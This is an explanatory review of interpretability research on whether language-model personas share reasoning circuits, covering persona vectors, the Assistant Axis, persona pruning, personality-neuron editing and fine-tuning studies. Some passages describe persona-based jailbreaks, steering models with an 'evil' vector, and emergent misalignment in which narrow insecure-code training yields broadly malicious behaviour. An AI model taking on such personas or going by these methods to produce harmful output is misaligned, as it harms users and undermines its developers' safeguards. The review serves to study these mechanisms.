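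Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how the method works. To find the vector for "evil", researchers have a model write responses under two kinds of prompt, one that calls for evil and one that calls for harmlessness. Another model scores the responses, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and clearly express the intended trait. They then average the activity at one layer over the tokens of each set and subtract:

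persona vector v = average activity in evil responses − average activity in harmless responses

To steer the model, they add the vector to the activity h at that layer as the model writes:

new h = h + c × μ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical length of the activity vector at that layer, and c sets the strength of the steering, so with c = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as a typical activity vector. Steering with the "evil" vector makes the model's responses more evil even when the prompt is neutral.

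Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when such directions form by looking for vectors for four traits in published copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from many points in pre-training. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training, although humour barely emerged even by the end. The earliest vectors were only roughly aligned with those from the end of pre-training, with a similarity of about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Vectors from early in pre-training still steered the finished chat model. The main findings also held for a second model, Apertus-8B.

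The race between pathways assumed that a gate was already available. If trait signals form this early, they can serve as gates while most of the model's skills are still developing. This timing favours neither view, because an early signal could help a network learn exceptions to a shared circuit or train separate circuits from the start.

Persona vectors can affect how a model reasons as well as its tone. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses vectors for roles in problem-solving, such as one that contrasts "Respond like a strategic planner" with "Do not plan or outline". In one example, the researchers steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning, towards an "arbiter" persona, and it stopped reasoning after it had committed to a solution. Changing when reasoning stops could make a character seem less able or more decisive even if it used the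 same reasoning circuits as other characters.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost". For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 responses. A judge model discarded responses that did not express the role, and the researchers averaged the role-playing model's activity across the rest to get a vector for each role.

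They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. According to Beckmann and Butlin, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers compared with the thousands of dimensions in the models' activity.

In all three models, the most important direction found with principal component analysis ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as "reviewer" and "consultant". The default Assistant was very close to one end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity of the default Assistant minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. This axis was similar to the first direction.

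Pushing the activity away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities. When the researchers told Qwen it was a debugger and asked for its name, it normally gave its real one. After moderate steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. After further steering, it played a coder who prayed to "the god of the code".

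Steering the model towards the Assistant end of the axis made persona-based jailbreaks less effective. In these jailbreaks, a user tries to get harmful answers by assigning the model a character who would give them. But a character's position on the axis does not determine everything about it. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but instructions to play a demon led to more harmful answers.

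The axis seems to have existed before post-training. When Lu and colleagues gave the pre-trained version of Gemma the role-play texts written by the chat version, the main directions of variation were nearly identical to those in the chat version. When they steered pre-trained models towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models completed sentences like "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants. Anthropic reports that axes extracted before and after post-training looked very similar. Post-training therefore did not have to create a signal for helpful professionals, although it could still have built new circuits that respond to that signal.

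The researchers also kept the activity from moving too far from the Assistant by raising its position along the axis to a set minimum whenever it fell below that level. This reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

The Assistant can therefore use its skills without moving towards other characters. Whether other characters can use the same skills is a separate matter.

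Models may distinguish characters partly by how clever they are supposed to be. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes the representation of more than 380 traits, chosen with the help of people's ratings of fictional characters. Two directions accounted for much of the variation, and the researchers interpret them as social warmth and intellectual competence. A competence signal could make the preschooler hold back answers in many subjects at once. It could instead select a weaker set of circuits, and the signal's existence does not show which of these happens.

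### Why a simple signal does not settle the matter

If characters mostly differ along a few directions, that fits the shared-circuit view well. The model could use the same planner for all 275 characters, with a few numbers setting how cautious, warm or clever each one is.

Averaging can hide differences in reasoning. A role vector averages the model's activity over every token in up to 1,200 responses, so a planning circuit that ran for a few tokens in a few responses would hardly change it. The questions were also meant to bring out differences in personality. One asked what the character thought of people who take credit for others' work, which doesn't require much problem-solving.

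In ordinary conversations, the few directions that make up persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activity during the Assistant's replies across the three models. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns the content and wording of the reply. Any differences between characters' reasoning circuits could be in that remainder.

A simple signal can also select between complicated circuits, as keys do when several models share one set of weights. Suppose a single number, s, is 1 for the Assistant and −1 for a villain. A network could have two planners, one that runs when s is above 0.5 and one that runs when s is below −0.5. Or it could have one planner in which s sets whether helping or harming people counts as success. In both networks, changing s from 1 to −1 turns a helpful plan into a villainous one. With four such numbers, each either high or low, a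 network could select among 16 separate planners.

Both of these networks would respond to steering, but ablating the Assistant's planner would distinguish them.

### Mechanisms dedicated to a character

Beckmann and Butlin argue that dedicated mechanisms support some personas, such as the Assistant and an "evil" persona. One reason they give is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They argue such training could hardly create evil medical advice and evil political opinions from nothing, so the gated paths that produce them must have existed before the training.

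They also cite studies in which steering worked best in a narrow band of central layers and had almost no effect in late ones. One would expect this whether the signal selects a path through the network or adjusts a shared circuit, because either way it has to arrive before the path is selected or the circuit has finished. The effective band may also be wider in some models. Lu and colleagues got their best results by restricting activity in layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 layers and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

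"Dedicated" can describe the mechanism that identifies a character or the mechanism that reasons for it. Kauvar's child features are dedicated in the former sense, and so are some of the attention heads that Poonia and Jain found. None of these results identifies a reasoning circuit that only one character uses. (Pruning experiments, which search for subnetworks specific to a persona, test this more directly.)

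Some of the evidence that Beckmann and Butlin describe points towards shared circuits. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activity that tracks how much the current persona likes a task. When the persona was the Assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but it was strongly active for phishing when the persona was evil. Two characters with opposed values had a common representation of preference, and this kind of result led Beckmann and Butlin to suggest in their footnote that personas largely share circuits. A shared planner could use a common representation of what a character wants, although separate planners could use it too.

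Their own preliminary experiments suggest that even the Assistant Axis does not represent only the Assistant. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually began presenting itself as a conscious being. Keeping its replies close to the Assistant end of the axis changed the model's activity during those replies, as expected, but barely changed it while the model read the user's messages. They infer that the model uses the same axis to represent the user during the user's turns.

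Another experiment changed only the stored information that attention heads could retrieve from the model's earlier replies, moving it about 15% along the Assistant Axis while leaving the conversation's text the same. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, and the edited model called itself a "language model" in all ten. The model therefore seems to reconstruct its current character partly from persona signals stored at earlier tokens. A character can persist this way without a continuously running circuit of its own.

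Some personas may affect the model's reasoning more deeply than others. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied whether adopting a persona changes what a model internally represents as true. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882, for instance, denies all knowledge of DNA. Beckmann and Butlin report that convincing historical roles left the model's representations of truth largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed them more broadly, along with later reasoning. (They also cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which a direction for truth did depend on the persona, so the evidence is not uniform.)

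An evil persona is therefore more likely to have its own reasoning circuits than Darwin or the preschool student. But a strong signal acting on shared circuits could also change what the model treats as true and how it reasons from there.

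## What pruning, feature comparison and damage tests show about personas

Several researchers report finding parts of a language model that belong to particular characters. Some prune the model, removing weights or neurons until only a part that can still play the character remains. Others compare which features are active for different characters, or alter the neurons linked to a personality and measure the effect on the model's other skills. These studies are less direct evidence for separate circuits than they seem, because a part that is enough to play one character may be just as necessary for every other character, and few of the experiments test for that.

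### Personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for a subset of weights that makes a model express a given personality without any instructions or further training. They ran models such as Llama 2 13B on a small set of texts typical of the persona and measured how active each input to each layer was. They then gave every weight a score:

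S = |w| × A

Here |w| is the absolute value of the weight, and A is the average activity of the input that the weight multiplies. For each neuron, a mask keeps the incoming weights with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so at 60% pruning every neuron keeps 40% of them. The score comes from Wanda, an existing pruning method, and the researchers also tried a variant based on another method, SparseGPT.

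The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 13B, as percentages of answers that matched the persona. A contrastive mask is one designed for pairs of opposite personas.

| Test | Persona described in the prompt | Best ordinary mask | Best contrastive mask | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power-seeking | 41.0 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 64.0 |
| Wealth-seeking | 44.0 | 58.5 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
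| Identifying hallucinations | 58.5 | 89.0 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Role-play from *Friends* | 18.4 | 41.8 | – | – |
| Role-play from *Sherlock* | 42.1 | 55.3 | – | – |

The masks beat prompting in every row, but some of the gains are less impressive than they look. The power-seeking test appears to offer two options per question. If so, guessing would score about 50%, and the ordinary masks barely do better than that. The role-play scores for prompting are also identical for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on all five sets of scripts, which suggests a copying error.

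The pruned networks kept most of their general ability. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell from 37.8% to 36.2% at worst, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 67.5% to 65.3%. Each personality's subnetwork therefore includes most of what the model needs to answer ordinary questions. The important question is whether different personalities' subnetworks use the same weights for this.

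### Why opposite personalities have similar masks

In one set of experiments, Ye and colleagues used the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types by four pairs of letters, such as I for introversion and E for extraversion. Psychologists do not consider it a valid test, but it gives a fixed set of styles to compare. The masks for opposite letters differed very little on average: 1.34% for introversion and extraversion, 1.08% for feeling and thinking, 0.76% for judging and perceiving, and 0.75% for intuition and sensing.

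The paper doesn't give a formula for these percentages, but they are most likely the share of positions where one mask keeps a weight and the other removes it. Suppose a layer has 100,000 weights and each mask keeps 40,000. If the masks differ at 1,340 positions (1.34%), each keeps 670 weights that the other removes. Both masks keep 39,330 of the 40,670 weights that at least one of them keeps, an overlap of 0.97. For a difference of 0.75%, the overlap is 0.98.

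The scoring formula makes the masks more similar, because |w| is the same for every persona and only A can differ. This high overlap is therefore weaker evidence for shared circuits than it looks. The example below uses invented numbers for five inputs to one neuron. The mask keeps the two weights with the highest scores.

| Input | Weight size | Activity, introvert | Activity, extravert | Score, introvert | Score, extravert |
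| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Inputs 3, 4 and 5 are three times as active for one personality as for the other. Both masks still keep inputs 1 and 2, because those have the largest weights, so the overlap is 1. If the masks ranked inputs by activity alone, the introvert mask would keep inputs 5 and 3, the extravert mask would keep 4 and 1, and the overlap would be 0.

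Some indirect evidence suggests that Wanda depends less on the sample text than SparseGPT does. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports that, at 60% pruning of Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of text changed benchmark scores by up to 4.44 points with Wanda and up to 18.79 points with SparseGPT. But SparseGPT also uses the text to adjust the weights it keeps, which could account for the difference.

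Contrastive masks have the opposite bias. The method scores each weight by its size and by how differently its input behaves for two opposed personas. The software excludes the weights it chose for the "seeking" persona from the mask for the "rejecting" persona, so the two masks have an overlap of 0 by design. A weight that both personas need can therefore appear in only one mask. Since one method makes masks look shared and the other makes them look separate, neither overlap shows which weights only one persona uses.

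Ye and colleagues also compared power-seeking and wealth-seeking, two personas chosen for their similarity. The personas' ordinary masks had an overlap of 0.40 with Wanda and 0.24 with the SparseGPT variant. Two random masks that each keep 40% of the weights would have an overlap of 0.25, because they would share 16% of all positions and together cover 64%. It would be strange for opposite personality types to share nearly everything while two similar personas share little more than random masks do, so the two sets of figures may rest on different definitions or settings.

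The researchers also compared the activity inside the pruned networks, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction.

| Networks compared | Layer 25 | Layer 39 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INFJ mask and INFP mask | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| ISTJ mask and ESTJ mask | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| No mask and INFJ mask | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| No mask and INFP mask | 0.44 | 0.83 |

In these examples, pruning changed the activity much more than the choice of personality did. Removing 60% of the weights disturbs a network in much the same way whichever persona the mask is for, so any two pruned networks would look alike. The pairs in the first two rows may also be atypical, because switching from one type to the other failed for them.

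One experiment provides causal evidence. Llama 3 8B answered the questionnaire as an ENFJ without a mask and as an INFP with one particular mask. Ye and colleagues then restored the missing weights one component at a time. With the full mask, the model scored 15 for perceiving and 4 for judging. Restoring part of the MLP in layer 3 changed these scores to 6 and 13, while restoring part of the attention in layer 0 left the preference for perceiving intact, at 17 and 2. So the mask produced an INFP partly by removing weights in layer 3 that favoured other answers. The experiment provides little evidence about the weights that the mask kept, or about whether other types need them too.

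### Masks that learn which neurons to keep

A mask can also be trained. In *Persona-Pruner*, Kim, Tack and colleagues (2026) gave every MLP neuron in Llama 3.2 3B a score and kept the highest-scoring 75% in each layer. They adjusted the scores, but not the model's weights, until the remaining network predicted a persona's answers well. They left the attention layers whole, so all personas shared those by design.

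The training examples came from a general collection of instructions and answers. For each persona, the researchers selected the 40% of instructions where the persona most changed the model's internal activity. They then had a larger model rewrite the answers in the persona's voice while keeping their meaning.

With a quarter of the MLP neurons removed, the average score on RoleBench, a role-playing test graded by another model, fell only from 83.35 to 81.20 out of 100. With the best general-purpose pruning method, the average was 48.43 at a similar model size.

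To compare personas, Kim and colleagues trained masks for ten invented users, including a financial analyst and a software developer, and measured the overlap for all 45 pairs. Personas with similar descriptions tended to have similar masks. The correlation was 0.645, so similarity between descriptions accounts for about 42% of the variation in overlap. Repeating the training with a different random seed produced almost exactly the same pattern of overlaps (a correlation of 0.989), which shows that the pattern was not an accident of one training run.

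These correlations show which pairs share more, but not how much any pair shares. Two masks that each keep 75% of the neurons must share at least half of all neurons, so their overlap can't fall below 0.5. Two random masks of this size would overlap by about 0.6.

The choice of questions could also produce the correlation. For example, one question selected for the financial analyst was how the stock market works. Personas with similar jobs and interests probably got similar questions, so their masks may be alike because of the topics rather than the personas.

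Much of the difference between the masks seems to be voice. When Kim and colleagues trained masks on selected questions with answers rewritten in the persona's voice, the score on their own role-playing test was 80.19. With the original answers, it fell to 39.36. With the rewritten answers but no selection of questions, it was 78.80. Training on rewritten answers strongly favors keeping neurons that help the model sound like the persona, and does little to favor keeping neurons for a special way of reasoning.

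The researchers also trained one mask on the combined data for all ten personas. It did worse than the individual masks for every persona, and they conclude that distinct subnetworks are necessary. But the common mask had to fit ten voices and ten sets of topics into the same number of neurons as each individual mask, so it would do worse even if all ten personas reasoned with the same circuits and differed only in tone and vocabulary.

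A learned mask can produce behaviour that the intact model lacks. Qwen2.5 3B scored 45.51 on RoleBench before pruning and 80.89 afterwards. Choosing which neurons to switch off is a form of training, so the remaining neurons may not be the ones the intact model uses when asked to play the persona.

### How low is an overlap of 21%?

*Persona Subgraphs* (Murugan, 2025) compared features instead of weights, using attribution graphs to trace which features influenced Gemma 2 2B's output as it played eight personas. The features of any two personas overlapped by 21.3% on average (range 15.9% to 27.1%). Each persona also had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features, most of them in layers 21 to 24 of the model's 26. Amplifying these features shifted the output towards that persona.

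An overlap of 21.3% sounds low partly because the measure ignores the parts that both masks leave out. *PADA* (2022), a paper on pruning speech models, gives an example in which two masks agree at half of their positions but have an overlap of only 0.33.

The overlap also depends on what else changes along with the persona. Suppose that each prompt activates 100 features: 30 general features that are always active, 30 for reasoning about the topic, 20 for the persona's voice and 20 for the exact wording. Suppose also that every persona uses the same features to reason about a given topic. The overlaps would then be as follows.

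| Prompts compared | Features in common | Features in either | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same persona, same topic, different wording | 80 | 120 | 0.67 |
| Same persona, different topics | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |
| Different personas, same topic | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |
| Different personas, different topics | 30 | 170 | 0.18 |

An accountant character and a schoolchild character use the same features to reason about a given topic. But a researcher who compared the accountant discussing tax with the schoolchild discussing dinosaurs would get a feature overlap of 0.18. This would look like evidence for separate circuits, even though the difference comes from the topics.

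Two baselines would prevent the mistake. The first is the overlap between two prompts for the same persona on the same topic, which is 0.67 here, so about a third of the features found in either prompt aren't shared even when nothing important has changed. The second is the overlap between two topics under one persona, which is 0.33. That is lower than the 0.43 for two personas on one topic, so in this example changing the topic changes the features more than changing the persona does. Murugan's 21.3% would be strong evidence that personas use different features if the same persona scored 60% across different prompts and topics, but no evidence if it scored 22%.

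*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes circuits for questions about capital cities in the same model, Gemma 2 2B. When the researcher swapped the place named in the question, early and late features seemed to differ in how well they carried over. This suggests that changing the subject of a question can change the features in a circuit even when no persona is involved, so comparisons between personas should include a baseline for changes of topic.

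### Late layers and wording

Murugan's signature features are in the last layers, which also makes it doubtful that they are for reasoning. Those layers may mainly choose the wording, as they often do in multilingual models. If the accountant says "The total comes to 95" and the schoolchild says "It's 95!", features for formal and childish phrasing would be active just before the output. An attribution graph would include these features because it is traced backwards from the output. Amplifying the childish ones would make the reply more childish, which would confirm that they affect the output but not that they help with the sum.

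Feature comparisons with better controls support this interpretation. *The Assistant in Disguise*, a blog post about the research in *Many Are My Names*, says the researchers discarded features that disappeared when they reworded the prompt, which serves much the same purpose as the first baseline. They also used messages expressing the same 25 emotions for the Assistant and for four role-play personas, which reduces differences in topic.

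In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the Assistant and all four personas shared 24 features at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22, so personas become more distinct in later layers. To find out what each feature does, the researchers amplified or suppressed it and had another model describe the effect.

| Effect of the feature | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes the tone, for example to formal or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
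| Brings in a subject, for example animals or teaching | 2 | 24 | 42 |

A persona called Poppy the dog, for instance, activated features for "dog", "cuteness", "childlike" and "gentle". Features like these were the main reason the personas shared fewer features in later layers. However, replying to an emotional message takes little planning or calculation, so this experiment would probably have missed any differences in reasoning circuits.

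The same research found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that was active in at least 99.8% of role-play replies and stories but in practically none of the Assistant's replies. A similar feature in the Gemma model made the writing more vivid and literary. When the researchers suppressed it, the model, playing an elven archivist named Lyra, no longer described her adjusting her spectacles and introduced her with "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." Lyra kept her name and job but sounded like the Assistant. So a model can have components that are active for some characters and not others, but the clearest examples so far affect how characters express themselves.

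Differences in the last few layers could still come from different reasoning. If a villain and a doctor make different plans, their words will differ too. Separating the two explanations requires both characters to answer in the same form. Poonia and Jain came close to this with their multiple-choice questions. The early MLP layers and middle attention layers they identified would be better places to look for differences in reasoning than the last few layers.

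### Damage from editing personality neurons

If a personality had its own neurons, changing them should not affect how well the model does mathematics. In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B with an existing editing method called NPTI. For each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), NPTI finds one group of neurons that are active more often when the model expresses a high level of the trait, and another group that are active more often when it expresses a low level. It then raises the activity of one group and suppresses the other while the model writes. A typical edit affects about 20,000 neurons.

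The unedited model solved 75.36% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics questions. Every edit lowered this score. The smallest drop was 5.16 percentage points (68 questions), for high conscientiousness. The largest was 66.03 points (871 questions), for low openness, which left the model solving only 9.33% of the problems. Edits towards a low level of a trait lowered the score by 40.79 points on average, compared with 16.00 points for edits towards a high level.

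The damage varied by skill. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the average drop was only 5 to 6 points, and on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, average accuracy changed by less than 2 points. Mathematics may be more sensitive because a single mistake in a long solution can make the final answer wrong.

Zheng and colleagues suspected that many of the edited neurons were not specific to personality. They measured each neuron's activity for high-trait and low-trait prompts and divided the difference between the two averages by the typical variation within each group. By this measure, between 21% and 41% of the neurons in layer 12 differed strongly, depending on the trait. If so many neurons respond to one trait, most of them must have other functions as well. The researchers therefore kept only neurons whose absolute difference was also in about the top 0.5%, which left around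 700 neurons per edit.

The table compares the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the older method and two versions of the narrower one. The weighted version edits the most trait-specific neurons more strongly than the rest.

| Test | Direction of edit | NPTI, about 20,000 neurons | Narrow selection | Narrow selection, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | High trait | −16.00 | −10.31 | −7.08 |
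| GSM8K | Low trait | −40.79 | −5.14 | −5.93 |
| HotpotQA | High trait | +0.48 | −1.60 | −1.04 |
| HotpotQA | Low trait | −1.46 | −1.38 | −1.04 |
| TriviaQA | High trait | −5.12 | −6.24 | −3.98 |
| TriviaQA | Low trait | −6.46 | −8.18 | −5.86 |

The narrower selection preserved much more of the model's mathematical ability. For low openness, the drop shrank from 66.03 points to 5.00. The exceptions included low extraversion, where the drop was still 17.89 points in the weighted version. Factual knowledge benefited less, and the unweighted version did worse on TriviaQA than NPTI did.

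Part of the improvement may come from gentler editing. For the mathematics test, Zheng and colleagues set the strength of their own edits to 0.8 and NPTI's to 1.4, although the two scales are not directly comparable. At a strength of 0.8, the unweighted edits gave an average personality score of 8.02 out of 10, compared with 9.43 for NPTI. Some of the preserved ability may therefore come from a weaker personality.

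Even so, the results suggest that a personality signal can be largely separate from mathematical reasoning, and that the two share some neurons. This separation fits the shared-circuit view well. The large losses under NPTI do not show that personalities have their own circuits, because changing 20,000 neurons at once could disrupt a shared circuit or make the model less likely to work through a problem step by step.

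### Persona steering in larger models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, used NPTI on a wider range of models and tests. They first compared four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All ten edits (high and low for each of the five traits) lowered average accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, by up to 39.5 points, and raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points.

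Opposite personalities are unlikely to all make a model better at following instructions and worse at reasoning, so the changes that the high and low versions of a trait share probably come from the editing itself. The difference between the two versions is better evidence of the trait's effect. Across models and tests, the high-openness versions scored an average of 11.17 points higher than the low-openness versions, while the low-neuroticism versions scored only 1.86 points higher than the high-neuroticism versions.

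Chen and colleagues then tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The edits affected BBH and GSM8K results most in the 7-billion-parameter model, while the effects in the 14-billion-parameter model were close to noise. The effects on instruction following remained strong at all sizes.

The effects increase up to 7 billion parameters partly because the researchers measured them in percentage points. The smallest model initially solved only 14.10% of the GSM8K problems and 11.70% of the BBH tasks, so it could not lose more than that. This limit does not explain the decrease after 7 billion parameters, because the largest model started with the highest scores, 89.58% on GSM8K and 78.16% on BBH.

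The larger model may keep personality and reasoning in more separate neurons, or it may have other ways to reach an answer when an edit disrupts one of them. The same edit may also have been weaker relative to the rest of the larger model's activity. Whichever explanation is right, the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned about equally well with any of the personalities, which fits both shared reasoning circuits and separate ones that are equally good. The trend also needs to be repeated, because it depends on a single model above 7 billion parameters.

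### What a double ablation would look like

Neither pruning study tested whether one persona's subnetwork was necessary for another persona. A double ablation could test this, like the one Csordás and colleagues ran on networks that had learned addition twice. The experiment could compare the Assistant and a villain on problems that both should solve the same way, such as finding the shortest route between several towns.

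The researchers would first use half of the problems to identify which parts of the model matter for the Assistant's route planning and which matter for the villain's. They would then switch off each set in turn and test both characters on the other half. If both characters solve 90% of the problems before any parts are switched off, the two views predict roughly the following accuracies.

| Parts switched off | Shared circuits: Assistant | Shared circuits: villain | Separate circuits: Assistant | Separate circuits: villain |
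| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The Assistant's planning parts | 30% | 30% | 30% | 88% |
| The villain's planning parts | 30% | 30% | 88% | 30% |
| Random parts, same number | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The prompts should be identical except for the persona, and the model should choose from a fixed list of routes, so that differences in wording can't affect the score. The researchers should also check that the villain still sounds like a villain after the ablation, in case they have only switched off the persona signal. They could replace each part's activity with its average over many problems, instead of forcing it to an unusual value, to avoid the kind of general disruption that may explain the NPTI results.

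If switching off either set disabled both characters, they might still have separate circuits, because two circuits can run through the same neurons. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with individual weights or features. If switching off each set affected only one character, the researchers would need to test other characters too. Jarvis and colleagues found pathways that are active in all contexts but one. In a test with only two characters, a pathway like that could seem to belong to the villain alone, even if every character except the Assistant used it.

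## What fine-tuning changes in existing circuits

A double ablation would show whether a finished model has separate planning circuits for two characters. Researchers can also compare a model before and after further training to see whether the training built new circuits or adjusted existing ones. The Assistant would be most likely to acquire its own circuits during post-training. Most comparisons so far have found adjusted circuits, but they mostly involve skills the model had before the training.

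### A wrapper around an old skill

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) started with transformers whose skills they had chosen, built with Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into a transformer's weights. One model counted how often a particular letter occurred in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned it to count a different letter.

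Suppose a model that counts a's is fine-tuned to count b's, and every training string has exactly two more b's than a's. The model can get every training answer right by counting the a's and adding 2, but on a string with three of each letter it will wrongly answer 5. Jain and colleagues planted correlations like this in some of their data, and the models tended to rely on them. These models kept the old skill and learned a small transformation of its output, which the researchers call a wrapper.

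Removing a few weights or neurons often made the old skill reappear. A simple linear readout of the model's internal activity could still recover the old answers, and further training on some of the original data revived the skill within a few updates. The same pattern appeared in small transformers trained to count and in language models trained on simple stories.

A rule that makes a schoolchild character subtract ten from every sum would be a wrapper of this kind. However, two conditions in the experiments made wrappers more likely. The old skill was usually relevant to the new task, and fine-tuning used much smaller updates than pre-training, as is common, which makes large changes less likely.

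### One circuit in four models

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested how a full language model, Llama-7B, and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of objects in boxes. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes (the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q, and so on), then ends with "Box F contains the" for the model to complete. Picking one of the seven objects at random would score 14%.

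Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that did the task as well as the whole model. They tested these heads by replacing the output of each remaining head with its average, then tested the same 72 in the fine-tuned versions. Goat-7B's developers had trained only a small add-on called a low-rank adapter, while Prakash and colleagues trained all the weights of FLoat-7B on the same data.

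| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, adapter only | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1%. Vicuna, the closest of these models to a chatbot, used almost exactly the circuit that pre-training had produced. In the arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the whole of Llama-7B, but the full improvement needed additional heads.

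When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in the arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had kept the circuit and added to it. But the overlap is at most 72/175, or 0.41, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that fine-tuning had replaced the circuit.

To find out which step had improved, the researchers invented cross-model activation patching, which gives two models the same prompt and copies a component's activity from one model into the other. Ordinary patching copies activity between two prompts in one model. Llama-7B became more accurate when given activity from the fine-tuned models' circuits, so the models still represented the information in compatible ways. All four models found the object by tracking its position in the text, and the fine-tuned ones carried better information about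 that position.

With this method, the researchers looked for changes only in attention heads. They treated every MLP layer as part of the circuit, so the experiment could not show whether fine-tuning had built something new in those layers.

### Rewired connections and copied heads

Llama-7B could already track boxes fairly well before fine-tuning. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued that studying such tasks might understate how much fine-tuning changes a model's circuits. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on five kinds of mathematics problem that the models initially did badly: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. They traced circuits at several points during training.

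The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components did, relative to the initial number of each. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, while the early layers changed little. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning formed new circuits by reorganizing connections. The same components can form a new circuit, just as the accountant and the schoolchild in the two-neuron example used the same neurons with different weights.

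However, comparing changes in components with changes in connections exaggerates the difference, because a component normally stays in a circuit as long as at least one of its important connections does. If nine of a component's ten important connections are replaced, nine connections count as changed but no components do. An "added" connection may also have existed before in a weaker form, since researchers include a connection only when it is important enough.

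In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on identifying the indirect object, a task it already did well, for up to 100 passes through the data. The table shows how strongly the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one. The last column shows how much of the circuit's preference came from heads outside the original circuit.

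| Passes through the data | Whole model | Circuit found at that point | Contribution of added heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

The added heads performed the same functions as the old ones, but they supplied only about a fifth of the circuit's preference after three passes and less than 2% after 100. Most of the improvement came from the original heads, whose existing functions grew stronger. Some that had copied the name only when other heads failed began copying it regularly. Even the heads that suppress the correct name became stronger.

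Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on sentences in which a random name replaced the correct one. The model got worse because existing heads lost their ability to copy the right name, and they found no new mechanism for suppressing it. The original mechanism returned after a few passes through correct data. Training a character to make mistakes could similarly damage a shared circuit, although training that still requires correct answers from other characters would favor preserving it.

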